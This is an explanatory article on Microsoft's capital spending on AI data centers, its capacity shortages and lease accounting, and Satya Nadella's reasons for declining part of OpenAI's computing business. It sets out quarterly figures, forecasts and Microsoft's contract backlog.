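# Microsoft's spending on AI data centers and Satya Nadella's views on the limits of capacity

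## What Microsoft spends on AI data centers

Microsoft, which makes Windows and Office, now earns a large part of its money by renting out computing. Its Azure business lets other organizations run software, store data and use AI models on Microsoft's machines over the internet. Azure's revenue rose 41 percent to more than $100 billion in the year to June 2026, out of more than $331 billion for the whole company, according to Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call. Azure's main rivals are Amazon and Google, and the industry calls companies with such worldwide cloud networks hyperscalers. Satya Nadella has been Microsoft's chief executive since 2014. He and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, hold a conference call with investors every quarter, and Hood reports the spending. Most of the figures below come from those calls.

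Nadella says customers want more computing than Microsoft can supply. Some of his critics say the company is building too little, and others say it is building too much. Both arguments depend on how much Microsoft spends and what it buys.

### What the money buys

An AI data center is a very large building, or a campus of them, full of server racks. Most of the AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The data center also has ordinary processors (CPUs), storage, fast network links, cooling equipment and a large electricity supply.

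Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers using a huge body of text and other data, which can take thousands of GPUs working in step for weeks or months. Serving a model, or inference, means running the finished model each time somebody makes a request. Each request takes little computing, but Microsoft's AI features had 900 million monthly users by the company's October 2025 earnings call, and their requests keep a great many chips busy around the clock. On the October 2024 earnings call, Nadella said that what a company can spend on training ultimately depends on what it earns from inference.

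Data center size is usually measured by electric power, in gigawatts (one gigawatt is a billion watts). Nadella said in October 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would grow to two gigawatts. In July 2026 he reported that the company had added another gigawatt in one quarter and would roughly double its capacity in two years. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had more than 400 data centers in 70 regions in the summer of 2025. Microsoft added 88 more over the next twelve months.

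Hood told investors on Microsoft's January 2025 earnings call that capacity takes "space", which is the land, building and power, and "kits", which are the servers that go inside. Microsoft makes a similar division in its accounts. Its "short-lived assets" are mainly processors and servers, while its long-lived assets are land, buildings and long leases, which Hood expects to earn money for 15 years or more. Space has to come first, and on the April 2025 earnings call she spoke of lead times running from two or three years up to seven.

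None of this spending is cleanly divided into AI and non-AI. The buildings that house AI also hold databases and ordinary business software, and an AI product such as ChatGPT uses plenty of conventional computing and storage alongside its GPUs. Hood's list of what the money is for includes Azure's customers, Microsoft's own products, its researchers, and the replacement of worn-out servers.

### The $80 billion plan and the reported totals

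In January 2025, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, wrote on the company's website that Microsoft was on track to invest about $80 billion in fiscal 2025 in data centers for training AI models and running AI and cloud applications. More than half would be spent in the United States. Fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025, so it was half over when Smith wrote. In May, Directions on Microsoft (2025), a publication that follows the company, reported that the $80 billion investment was still on track.

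Hood's quarterly totals for the same twelve months add up to about $88 billion of capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on assets that last for years. Her figure covers the whole company, including offices, while Smith was writing about data centers, so the $8 billion gap does not show that Microsoft overshot.

Her figure also includes finance leases but not operating leases. A finance lease is a rental so long or so comprehensive that accountants treat it much like a purchase. Microsoft counts its full value as capex when the lease begins, even though the payments are spread over years. An operating lease is an ordinary rental and never counts as capex. Smith did not explain whether his $80 billion included leases, but it probably included some, since Microsoft paid only about $65 billion in cash for property and equipment that year.

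Quarter by quarter, Hood has reported the following capex, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September | 20.0 | 34.9 | 45.2 |
| October–December | 22.6 | 37.5 | over 50 (forecast) |
| January–March | 21.4 | 31.9 | |
| April–June | 24.2 | 41.0 | |
| Full year | 88.2 | 145.3 | |

Microsoft's capex doubled in seven quarters, from $22.6 billion in the last quarter before Smith's post to $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026. In January and April 2025, Hood told investors that capex would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. Instead it grew faster, by about 65 percent compared with about 58 percent the year before.

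Single quarters can mislead, though. On Microsoft's April 2026 earnings call, Hood said spending dipped to $31.9 billion in early 2026 because of the normal unevenness of construction and the timing of finance leases. If a large lease starts in June instead of July, its whole value counts toward the earlier quarter and fiscal year.

### One quarter taken apart

Microsoft's capex was $41 billion in the quarter from April to June 2026. Roughly two thirds, or about $27 billion, went to short-lived assets such as processors and servers, which leaves nearly $14 billion for long-lived assets. Finance leases, primarily for large data center sites, came to $5.6 billion. If nearly all of that counts as long-lived, about $8 billion remains for land, construction and other long-lived assets.

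Microsoft paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment in the same quarter. The $41 billion figure includes $5.6 billion of leases, which Microsoft pays for later. Without the leases, it is $35.4 billion. The small remaining difference is due to timing, because Microsoft often receives goods in one quarter and pays for them in the next.

In July to September 2025, about half of the $34.9 billion Microsoft spent went to short-lived assets, and finance leases accounted for $11.1 billion. In the same quarter of 2026, the short-lived share was about three quarters, according to Hood's remarks in *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Spending on processors and servers therefore roughly doubled, from about $17 billion to about $34 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to about $11 billion.

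Microsoft had said that the mix would move this way. Hood said in January 2025 that the company had spent first on power and space because it was short of both, and that spending would then shift back toward servers, which track revenue more closely. However, some of the recent fall in spending on long-lived assets comes from a change in accounting.

Higher prices also inflate the totals. Hood attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion she forecast in April for calendar 2026 to higher component prices. That money buys no additional computing, so anyone who judges capacity growth by capital spending alone will overestimate it.

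### How $190 billion became $170 billion

Microsoft has lowered its spending forecast for calendar 2026 twice. Hood expected roughly $190 billion in April 2026, approximately $175 billion in July, and approximately $170 billion in October. At least the first and larger cut did not mean that the company was losing confidence.

That step was an accounting change. From July 2026 Microsoft assumes that its data centers and offices will last 25 years, up from 15. For buildings it owns, this spreads the cost over more years, so a $1 billion data center now takes $40 million a year off reported profit instead of about $67 million. Hood expected this to add very little to operating income in fiscal 2027. The change matters more for leases. Under American accounting rules, one test for a finance lease is whether it lasts for the major part of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly read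 as 75 percent or more. A 15-year lease on a new building counts as a finance lease if the building is assumed to last 15 years, because the lease covers its whole life. If the building is assumed to last 25 years, the same lease covers 60 percent of its life and, unless it meets one of the other tests, becomes an operating lease, which is not included in capex.

Microsoft still occupies the building and owes the rent. Hood said that apart from this effect, the company's investment plans for the year had not changed, and Huamani (2026) reported the same for the Associated Press in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*. Capex from July 2026 onward is not strictly comparable with earlier capex. The $45.2 billion in the table would have been larger under the old assumption, but Hood did not say by how much.

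The drop from $175 billion to $170 billion had a different cause. Hood's forecast of more than $50 billion for July to September already allowed for the change in leases, but the actual figure fell about $5 billion short, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*. Hood said outside companies had been late in delivering computing capacity that Microsoft was to rent. These rentals were presumably finance leases, since the delay would not otherwise have lowered capex. She expects the capacity in the first half of 2027, so the spending moves out of calendar 2026 but stays within fiscal 2027, and the delay would barely change the fiscal-year total.

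Journalists and readers often confuse fiscal and calendar years. In July 2025 Hood forecast more than $30 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, which ran from July to September 2025. Fortune reported this as "the first quarter of 2026", which most people would take to mean January to March 2026. It would also be a mistake to compare Smith's $80 billion with Hood's $190 billion and conclude that spending had more than doubled in a year. The first number is a data center plan for the twelve months to June 2025, and the second is a companywide forecast for the twelve months to December 2026. Capex rose by 65 percent from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026. The current forecast of $170 billion for calendar 2026 is about 44 percent more than the $118 billion for calendar 2025, and the increase would be somewhat larger without the accounting change.

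### How heavy the spending is

Even for Microsoft these are large sums. Capex equaled about 31 percent of revenue in fiscal 2025 and about 44 percent in fiscal 2026.

The strain is clearest in free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates from its operations minus what it pays for property and equipment. In July to September 2024, Microsoft's operations generated $34.2 billion and it paid $14.9 billion for property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of $19.3 billion. Two years later, operations generated $58 billion, about 70 percent more, but payments for property and equipment had risen to $39.4 billion. This absorbed the whole increase and left free cash flow of $18.6 billion. Microsoft returned $10.2 billion of that to shareholders through dividends and share purchases.

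Leases also make free cash flow harder to interpret. In July to September 2025, it rose by a third to $25.7 billion even though capex had jumped. Hood said at the time that this was because a large part of that quarter's capex consisted of finance leases, which had not yet required much cash. Payments on operating leases, by contrast, reduce operating cash flow as they fall due, and Hood has mentioned the growth of these leases as a drag on it.

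She expects free cash flow to stay positive through fiscal 2027. In October 2026, she added that Microsoft would draw on "additional sources of funding" when the terms looked attractive, but did not say what kind or how much (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*). She also expects capex to accelerate in the first half of 2027, mostly for processors and the rented capacity that arrives late.

Microsoft's competitors are spending on the same scale. The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, are forecast to have a combined capex of $700 billion or more in 2026. Microsoft's $170 billion would be at most about a quarter of that. By July, as Huamani noted, its competitors had been steadily raising their forecasts, while Microsoft had not changed its underlying plan.

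## Nadella's case that supply is the limit

On an episode of the technology and investing podcast BG2 released around November 1, 2025, Nadella said that Microsoft had chips it could not use. He appeared with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and buys much of its computing from Microsoft. The host, Brad Gerstner, asked whether the industry might end up with a glut of computing. Nadella replied that the biggest issue was power and "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power." Otherwise, he said, there might be "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," which was already his problem. TechRadar quoted him as saying that he lacked "warm shells to plug into," meaning data center buildings with power and cooling in place, ready for servers.

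Nadella was complaining of a shortage of finished buildings connected to power, which can occur even in a region with spare electricity. PC Gamer took the remark to mean something slightly different, that there was too little electricity. Nadella did not say how many chips were idle, or for how long. A few days earlier, on Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, Hood had similarly told investors that the company had been short of space or power, rather than processors, for several years.

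### From grid connection to live service

A new data center needs land and a utility's commitment to supply electricity. The utility has to check whether its network can carry the load, and often has to build a substation or new lines, which can take several years. The largest new campuses may need two gigawatts, according to TechSpot, as much as some US states use. Constructing the building and installing electrical and cooling equipment commonly takes another year or two, though some work can overlap with the grid work. Large transformers alone can take two years or more to arrive. Technicians then spend weeks or months installing the racks, connecting them to power, cooling and the network, and testing them before Microsoft can charge customers.

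Chips take much less time to get than buildings, so Microsoft can order them long after construction begins. But it still has to order before it knows exactly when the building will be ready. Ordering late leaves an expensive building empty, while a construction delay can leave chips that were ordered on time in storage. Each of Microsoft's Fairwater data centers has hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, so a single delay can leave a lot of hardware unused.

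Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over six years, according to its January 2026 earnings call. If $1 billion of chips lost value evenly over that period, they would lose about $167 million a year, so six months in storage would waste about $83 million. The real loss is probably larger, because faster chips come out every year and a new chip earns the most at the start of its life. Microsoft spent roughly $27 billion on processors and servers from April to June 2026. By the same calculation, installing them a month sooner would be worth about $375 million.

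TechCrunch, a technology news site, concluded from the podcast that Microsoft had apparently ordered more chips than its contracted power could run. Its account and Nadella's describe the same idle chips but differ over whether Microsoft planned badly. In TechCrunch's favor, somebody did mistime the orders or the buildings, and Microsoft had reportedly given up some data center leases earlier that year. However, a company with many idle chips and no prospect of powering them would have slowed its purchases. Hood announced that same week that Microsoft would spend more on processors, and by the end of December the company had added nearly a gigawatt of capacity. The stockpile was probably a timing problem that lasted months rather than years.

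### The end of the shortage keeps moving

Hood has several times forecast when supply would catch up with demand. The table lists each forecast with the year-over-year Azure growth that Microsoft reported on the same call.

| Earnings call | Hood's forecast | Azure growth |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Supply roughly in line with demand by June 2025 | 31% |
| April 2025 | Some AI shortages beyond June 2025 | 33% |
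| July 2025 | Shortages through December 2025 | 39% |
| October 2025 | Shortages through at least June 2026 | 40% |
| January 2026 | Demand exceeds supply, no end date | 39% |
| April 2026 | Shortages through at least December 2026 | 40% |
| July 2026 | Demand exceeds supply, no end date | 43% |
| October 2026 | Demand still exceeds supply | 48% |

"I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," Hood said in October 2025. She said demand had grown across many products at once, faster than the company expected. Microsoft was adding a lot of capacity but still did not have enough, and Azure's growth was speeding up. Late construction could have caused the same run of missed dates, but if it had been the main cause, Azure's growth would probably have slowed while it waited for machines.

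The shortage has also gained more causes since the podcast. In April 2026, an analyst asked Hood whether Microsoft could get through the physical limits on its supply. She was confident that it could, and said much of the remaining work was the short-term task of getting processors and storage into place. Component prices were rising by then, and 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉* that higher memory and storage costs came up again in October. The new problem in October was the late delivery of rented capacity.

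That delay looks like the earlier shortage of finished buildings, this time at other companies' sites. Much of the rented capacity comes from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN that mainly rent out AI chips. Business Insider used satellite images to look for the cause, and ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of its findings, describes construction delays at the partners' data centers. So a year after Nadella's remark, the shortage of finished buildings is still a bottleneck, and expensive components have added to it.

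### Getting more from the same machines

Microsoft has responded mainly by building, adding about a gigawatt of capacity in each of the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. It has also shortened what it calls dock-to-live time, which runs from a chip's arrival at the loading dock until it starts earning revenue. Nadella said on Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call that this time fell by nearly half for new GPUs in the company's largest regions over fiscal 2026. The Fairwater site in Wisconsin opened in April 2026, six weeks early, which let Microsoft start earning from it sooner.

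Better software can increase capacity, as more chips do. Engineers can, for example, group requests so that a GPU spends less time idle, or send easy questions to a smaller model. In October 2025, Nadella reported that output per GPU had risen by over 30 percent since the start of the quarter for two of OpenAI's most widely used models. In July 2026, he said that throughput for Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants, had quadrupled since January. These figures cover different workloads, and neither applies to the whole fleet.

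Microsoft has to ration the remaining capacity, and it serves its own products first. Hood said in October 2025 that the company prioritizes Copilot in its office software, security features and GitHub, its service for storing and sharing code. Its researchers and product teams also get a protected share, and some new servers replace old ones. Azure's outside customers get the rest, so Azure "probably does bear most of the revenue impact." Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*, wrote that it was unclear how much this would affect those customers.

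In January 2026, Hood said that Azure would have grown by more than 40 percent instead of 39 percent if Microsoft had given it all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. The difference is the minimum growth Azure lost to the company's other uses of those GPUs, but it does not show how much more outside customers would have bought if there had been no shortage. Nadella defended dividing the GPUs this way, saying that a Copilot customer is also valuable over many years and that Microsoft should not maximize one business at the expense of the others.

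Azure's growth rate therefore partly reflects how Microsoft divides its computing capacity. Hood told investors to treat her Azure forecast as an "allocated capacity guide," meaning that it depends on how much computing Microsoft lets Azure sell. Azure can have a good quarter because more machines arrived or because Copilot received fewer of them.

In June 2026, Microsoft even sought extra capacity for GitHub from Amazon, its largest cloud rival, as Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*. Microsoft had been moving GitHub onto Azure, but GitHub was growing too fast for Azure to keep up.

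### Why Microsoft is dropping some rented capacity

In November 2026, several reports seemed to contradict the claim that capacity was short. Microsoft was cutting its neoclouds to a few key suppliers while building more of its own capacity, according to a CNBC report summarized in Blanco's *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (2026). It had turned down an option to more than double the capacity it rents in Texas from Nscale, another neocloud. The larger deal could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026), relaying a Reuters report. Microsoft had also let a rental contract with Oracle lapse and spent recent months switching off the rented machines.

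The Nscale decision is the easier one to reconcile with a shortage. The option was for additional capacity, so refusing it took no running machines away from customers. Microsoft may expect its own buildings to be cheaper or more reliable than a supplier's, particularly after other suppliers delivered late. Or it may expect the shortage to ease by the time the capacity would be ready. The reports do not show which explanation is right.

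The Oracle case is harder to reconcile with a shortage, because those machines were already running. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, the hardware used older Nvidia chips and no longer met Microsoft's specifications. The contract dated from 2023 and reportedly served Bing's AI assistant, and newer agreements with Oracle will probably continue, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026). But Oracle had said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20 percent above the original price. If other customers will pay more for chips of that age, Microsoft gave up capacity that still had market value. Its shortage is therefore narrower than "demand exceeds supply" suggests,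 because it needs modern capacity that it can move between uses, at a price that leaves a profit.

### How well the case holds up

Azure's growth is the best evidence for Nadella's view. Its revenue rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, which Bishop noted was the first quarterly figure Microsoft had published for Azure. That implies revenue of about $22.4 billion a year earlier, an increase of almost $11 billion. Microsoft plans to double its capacity in two years, which is growth of about 41 percent a year. If supply limits Azure, its revenue should grow at roughly the same pace as capacity, and it has, at 40 to 48 percent. The comparison is loose because Azure shares that capacity with Copilot and prices change. Revenue and capacity would also grow together, without any shortage, if Microsoft had forecast demand perfectly.

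Azure's growth when capacity arrives unexpectedly is a better test. In April 2026, Hood forecast growth of 39 to 40 percent for the next quarter, and the result was 43 percent. She attributed the difference mainly to efficiency gains and earlier delivery of new capacity, which Azure "quickly monetized." Growth had also beaten her forecast the previous quarter after capacity arrived early, so customers had evidently been waiting for it. Still, companies tend to forecast cautiously, and part of the unexpected growth reported in July came from a change in how GitHub charges for Copilot.

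GitHub Copilot began billing by usage in June 2026, which gave customers a reason to cut back. Instead, Nadella said, use of the credits that pay for GitHub's more autonomous AI features more than doubled in the following quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). This is evidence that at least some of the demand survives when people have to pay for each additional task.

One weakness of this case is that most of the evidence comes from Nadella and Hood, for whom a shortage is a convenient explanation both for heavy spending and for any quarter in which Azure disappoints. No outsider can count the orders Microsoft turned away, and in October 2025 Hood declined to estimate lost sales. Some of the demand also comes from Microsoft itself. Its office software customers can use a basic version of Copilot at no extra charge, so heavy use does not show what they would pay for it. The rental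 from Amazon and the higher renewal prices at Oracle are more persuasive, because in both cases someone is spending money to get more computing. Oracle, though, has an interest in advertising how well its old chips sell.

Even a real shortage is weak evidence that demand will last. Customers want more computing at today's prices and with today's budgets, but prices could rise, or investors could stop funding the AI companies that buy much of it. The shortage could then end while Microsoft's buildings still had decades of use left. Hood responded in January 2026 that customers had already signed contracts covering most of the useful life of many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying. These contracts greatly reduce the risk on the chips, provided the customers can pay. They reduce the risk on the buildings much less, because the buildings are assumed to last 25 years, about four times as long as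 the servers inside them.

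## OpenAI and the charge that Microsoft built too little

Until January 2025, Microsoft was the only cloud company OpenAI could buy computing from. OpenAI now buys from several of Microsoft's rivals as well, and some critics say Microsoft should have built enough capacity to keep the business. Nadella says he chose to turn much of it down.

### How OpenAI became free to buy elsewhere

OpenAI needs to buy computing from cloud companies to train and run its models, and it can reach their customers by offering its models on their platforms. It sells finished software, such as ChatGPT, and access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Microsoft at first had exclusive rights to all of this. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI described Azure as its exclusive cloud provider for research, products and the API.

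Microsoft gave up part of that position on January 21, 2025, the day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project. Microsoft announced that it now had a right of first refusal on new capacity, meaning OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each contract first and could go elsewhere if it declined. Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. The new terms allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle and others, GeekWire reported. OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Azure, and Microsoft kept its share of OpenAI's revenue and its right to use OpenAI's technology in products such as Copilot. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy Azure services.

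Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud capacity between January and October 2025, so it had probably declined to supply much of what OpenAI ordered from others in that period. On the October 2025 earnings call, Nadella said that each time Microsoft turned some business down, he felt better the next day, as Millward reported.

The right of first refusal ended that same month, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit public benefit corporation. According to Microsoft's October 2025 announcement, OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services and was free to buy computing from other companies. OpenAI published the same terms. It could run ChatGPT and its other finished products on any cloud, but its API had to stay on Azure, except for US national security customers. That restriction would last until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached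 artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI that matches people at most work. Microsoft kept a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and rights to its models and products through 2032.

Microsoft kept its hold on the API for six more months. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in early 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on Microsoft's website that nothing had changed. Any "stateless" API request, meaning one that the model handles without remembering earlier ones, would still run on Azure, even if it came through Amazon. In April they dropped the restriction. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, according to matching April 2026 announcements from the two companies. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner," and new products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.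 Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology still run through 2032 but are no longer exclusive. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google by then.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue has always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, according to the joint statement, so Microsoft can collect money from computing that Oracle or Amazon paid to build. OpenAI will pay this share through 2030, up to a total cap that the companies agreed on in April. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also gains value if OpenAI grows, wherever its models run. Turning down OpenAI's orders therefore cost Microsoft less than it would have cost an ordinary supplier.

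### The lead that Microsoft gave up

Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the criticism to Nadella in November 2025, as a guest interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that in 2023 Microsoft had moved earlier than anyone to lease data centers, start construction and secure power, and was on course to overtake Amazon as the largest provider of computing infrastructure by 2028 at the latest. But in the second half of 2024, he said, it paused. It stopped work on some sites and gave up others it had planned to lease, which Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle then took. Early in 2025, analysts reported that Microsoft had canceled leases.

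Before the pause, SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. By November 2025 it expected about 9.5. It also expected Oracle to grow from a fifth of Microsoft's size to larger than Microsoft by the end of 2027. Patel conceded that Oracle's returns were below Microsoft's standard, but said Oracle still made a gross margin of 35 percent on the work. In his view, Microsoft had created a new hyperscaler by turning down the business and giving up its right of first refusal.

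These are one firm's estimates, though Nadella did not dispute the pause or the numbers. If the dates are right, Microsoft cut back its plans before it relaxed OpenAI's exclusivity. That order fits with Microsoft deciding not to build everything OpenAI wanted, then letting OpenAI get capacity elsewhere.

The forecast of 9.5 gigawatts looks low compared with what Microsoft has reported since. At its recent pace of about a gigawatt a quarter, Microsoft would add 8 gigawatts over the two years in which it plans to double its capacity. That would bring its total to about 16 gigawatts, more than SemiAnalysis expected even before the pause. Microsoft and SemiAnalysis may be measuring power differently, since a whole site's power is larger than the power that reaches its servers. Microsoft also sped up, and Nadella told Patel that it was already starting many more projects.

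Doubling would also make Microsoft much harder to catch. Oracle, which is starting at a fifth of Microsoft's size, would have to grow more than tenfold over roughly the same period to pass it.

### Nadella's reasons for the pause

Nadella's main reason was that he did not want Microsoft to be "a hoster for one company." A hoster, as he uses the word, rents out bare machines, while a hyperscaler also sells the databases, storage and software that run alongside them. He said much of Microsoft's profit would come from those extras, and that a few giant contracts for bare machines could crowd out the customers who buy the extras. Those contracts would also be temporary, and he wanted to plan for the next 50 years. Microsoft's cloud business did have a gross margin of 65 percent in April to June 2026, according to its July 2026 earnings call, nearly twice Patel's figure for Oracle. But gross margin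 does not account for how much capital a business ties up, and less profitable work can still be worth doing if it does not displace anything better.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked what would happen if ordinary companies bought their AI from OpenAI or Anthropic instead of a cloud provider. The AI labs would then be the platform, and most of the demand for computing would come from them. Nadella answered that a working application needs more than calls to a model, and that Azure offered OpenAI's models alongside others, with a database and storage. In July 2026 he reported that the number of customers building with models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since January, which supports his answer. However, part of Azure's appeal in November 2025 was that OpenAI's API was exclusive to it, and since April 2026 Amazon and Google have been free to offer OpenAI's models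 too.

He also expected that any AI lab that grew large enough would run its own data centers. Meta might rent capacity for a while, he said, but "ultimately they're all going to be first-party." A supplier that had built data centers for such a customer would then be left with them. OpenAI's part in Stargate fits this prediction, but it is weak evidence because Microsoft's refusals helped push OpenAI to look elsewhere. Anthropic has agreed to rent from Microsoft until 2033, so at least one large lab still expects to rent for years.

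Changes in chips gave Nadella a reason to build more slowly. Each new generation of Nvidia hardware packs more power into a rack and needs different cooling, so a building designed for one generation may be poorly suited to the next. Nvidia was also releasing new generations faster. Nadella did not want to spend four or five years depreciating a huge fleet of identical chips, and he asked whether it made sense to "overbuild three and a half in 2027," meaning gigawatts, or to spread that capacity over 2027 and 2028.

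That is a good argument for delaying construction but a weaker one for giving up sites. Hood told investors in July 2026 that Microsoft can put off buying processors until late in a project and can reschedule much of its construction. She was explaining how Microsoft would cope with a fall in demand, but the same flexibility would have let it keep more sites in 2024 and decide later what to put in them. Leases are less flexible than owned land, though, because Microsoft must pay rent whether or not the building is full.

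Renting can limit this risk, as it did with the Oracle contract that Microsoft let lapse in 2026. Nadella had said on the podcast that Microsoft bought capacity from Oracle. When those chips grew old, Microsoft could stop renting them, as Deccan Chronicle reported, and Oracle had to find another use for them. If Oracle can rent out old chips at a premium, as it says, being stuck with them is less costly than Nadella feared.

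Nadella also wanted capacity in Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the United States, partly because some governments restrict where companies may process data. A European customer's request, for example, cannot always be processed in Texas. Dylan Patel suggested that distance matters less as AI systems take on tasks that last minutes or hours, since the fraction of a second it takes to send data across an ocean is then trivial. Nadella agreed about speed, but said that the data rules would remain and that some applications need their storage close by.

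### The fungible fleet

Several of these reasons rest on what Nadella calls a fungible fleet, meaning computing capacity that can switch between training, serving models and ordinary cloud work, and between customers. Training needs a very fast network between the chips, while serving works better with chips spread around the world, close to users and their data. A fungible fleet needs suitable buildings in suitable places, and software that can replace one job on a group of machines with another.

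Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI division, said on the podcast that the company could link its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin to work on a single training job. Nadella said that between such jobs, the same machines could generate training data or serve finished models.

Fungibility can be an argument against the pause as well as for it. If Microsoft can easily move capacity between customers, building for OpenAI is less risky, because other customers can use the machines when OpenAI leaves. Nadella's argument is strongest if the sites he gave up were unsuitable for other work, for instance because they were remote and good only for training. He implied that such sites were among them but didn't identify any. If Patel is right about who took the sites, some went to Google and Amazon. Both companies also run worldwide clouds for a wide mix of customers, so at least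 some of that capacity was probably useful for more than training OpenAI's models.

### Whether Microsoft could have used the capacity itself

Dylan Patel then asked why Microsoft could not have built the missing 3.5 gigawatts and used them for Azure, its office software and GitHub Copilot instead of OpenAI. Nadella replied that he might want to build in a different location. He said the pause meant Microsoft wanted a different mix of workloads, locations and timing, not that it had decided against building.

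This is the weakest part of his reply. Microsoft was short of capacity for its own products throughout the following year, and it eventually sought Amazon's help to keep GitHub running. Nadella told Patel that capacity in the United States was "super important." The extra sites would not have ended the shortage right away, because the gap SemiAnalysis identified is for 2028 and new sites take years to finish, but some of the leased buildings might have opened by 2026.

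Another likely explanation, which Nadella did not mention, is that Microsoft underestimated demand. In January 2025, soon after the pause, Hood still expected the shortage to end by June, so Microsoft had little reason to keep extra sites. On this reading, Nadella had sound reasons not to build everything for OpenAI, but Microsoft cut more than it would have if it had foreseen its own needs.

Microsoft's rental deals support the same conclusion. Patel asked how the pause fitted with the agreements Microsoft had just signed with the neoclouds IREN, Nebius and Lambda. Nadella said he was happy to rent once he could see the demand, including when "we don't have capacity but we need capacity and someone else has that." Renting let Microsoft wait until it had customers and limited its commitment to the length of the contract. But Microsoft had to pay the suppliers' profit margins and depend on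 their construction schedules, which slipped in 2026.

### How much of the business depends on OpenAI

Microsoft reports its backlog, the revenue that business customers have contracted to pay but Microsoft has not yet earned. Accountants call this remaining performance obligation. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* and, for September 2026, its *FY27 Q1* release.

| End of quarter | Backlog ($ billion) |
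|---|---|
| June 2025 | 368 |
| September 2025 | 392 |
| December 2025 | 625 |
| March 2026 | 627 |
| June 2026 | 678 |
| September 2026 | 677 |

Microsoft's backlog jumped by $233 billion in the quarter when OpenAI made its $250 billion commitment. Over the year to June 2026, it grew by 84 percent with OpenAI and by 25 percent without. These growth rates imply that OpenAI accounts for at least 32 percent of the backlog. If none of the $368 billion backlog in June 2025 had come from OpenAI, growth of 25 percent would have brought other customers' contracts to about $460 billion a year later, leaving $218 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI already had some Azure contracts in June 2025, so its true share was larger.

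OpenAI's share of revenue is smaller but has been rising. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded that amount in fiscal 2026, including the revenue share. That was about 7 percent of the company's revenue. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed $6 billion, equal to three months of payments at that year's average rate. In the next quarter, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, or about 11 percent of its total, according to the quarterly filing cited in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). This was more than Microsoft made from Xbox.

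Hood gave a more reassuring figure in July 2026, when she said that nearly 90 percent of the year's $214 billion in cloud revenue came from customers other than "frontier model companies," the labs that build the most advanced AI models. But Microsoft's cloud revenue includes subscriptions to its office software, which hundreds of millions of people use for ordinary work. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, instead compared OpenAI's payments with Microsoft's AI revenue alone. Both figures can be right. Hood's is more useful for judging whether Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI, which it clearly could. Corden's is more relevant to the data centers, because most of the new ones are supposed to earn AI revenue.

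These numbers strengthen Nadella's case against hosting one company. Even after Microsoft had turned down much of OpenAI's business, OpenAI accounted for about a third of the backlog, and accepting the rest would have made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is becoming a second large customer. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages just under $7 billion a year, less than OpenAI brought in during a single quarter. The commitment also protects Microsoft less than a contract of the same size with a bank or a retailer would, because a slump in AI would hurt both Anthropic and OpenAI.

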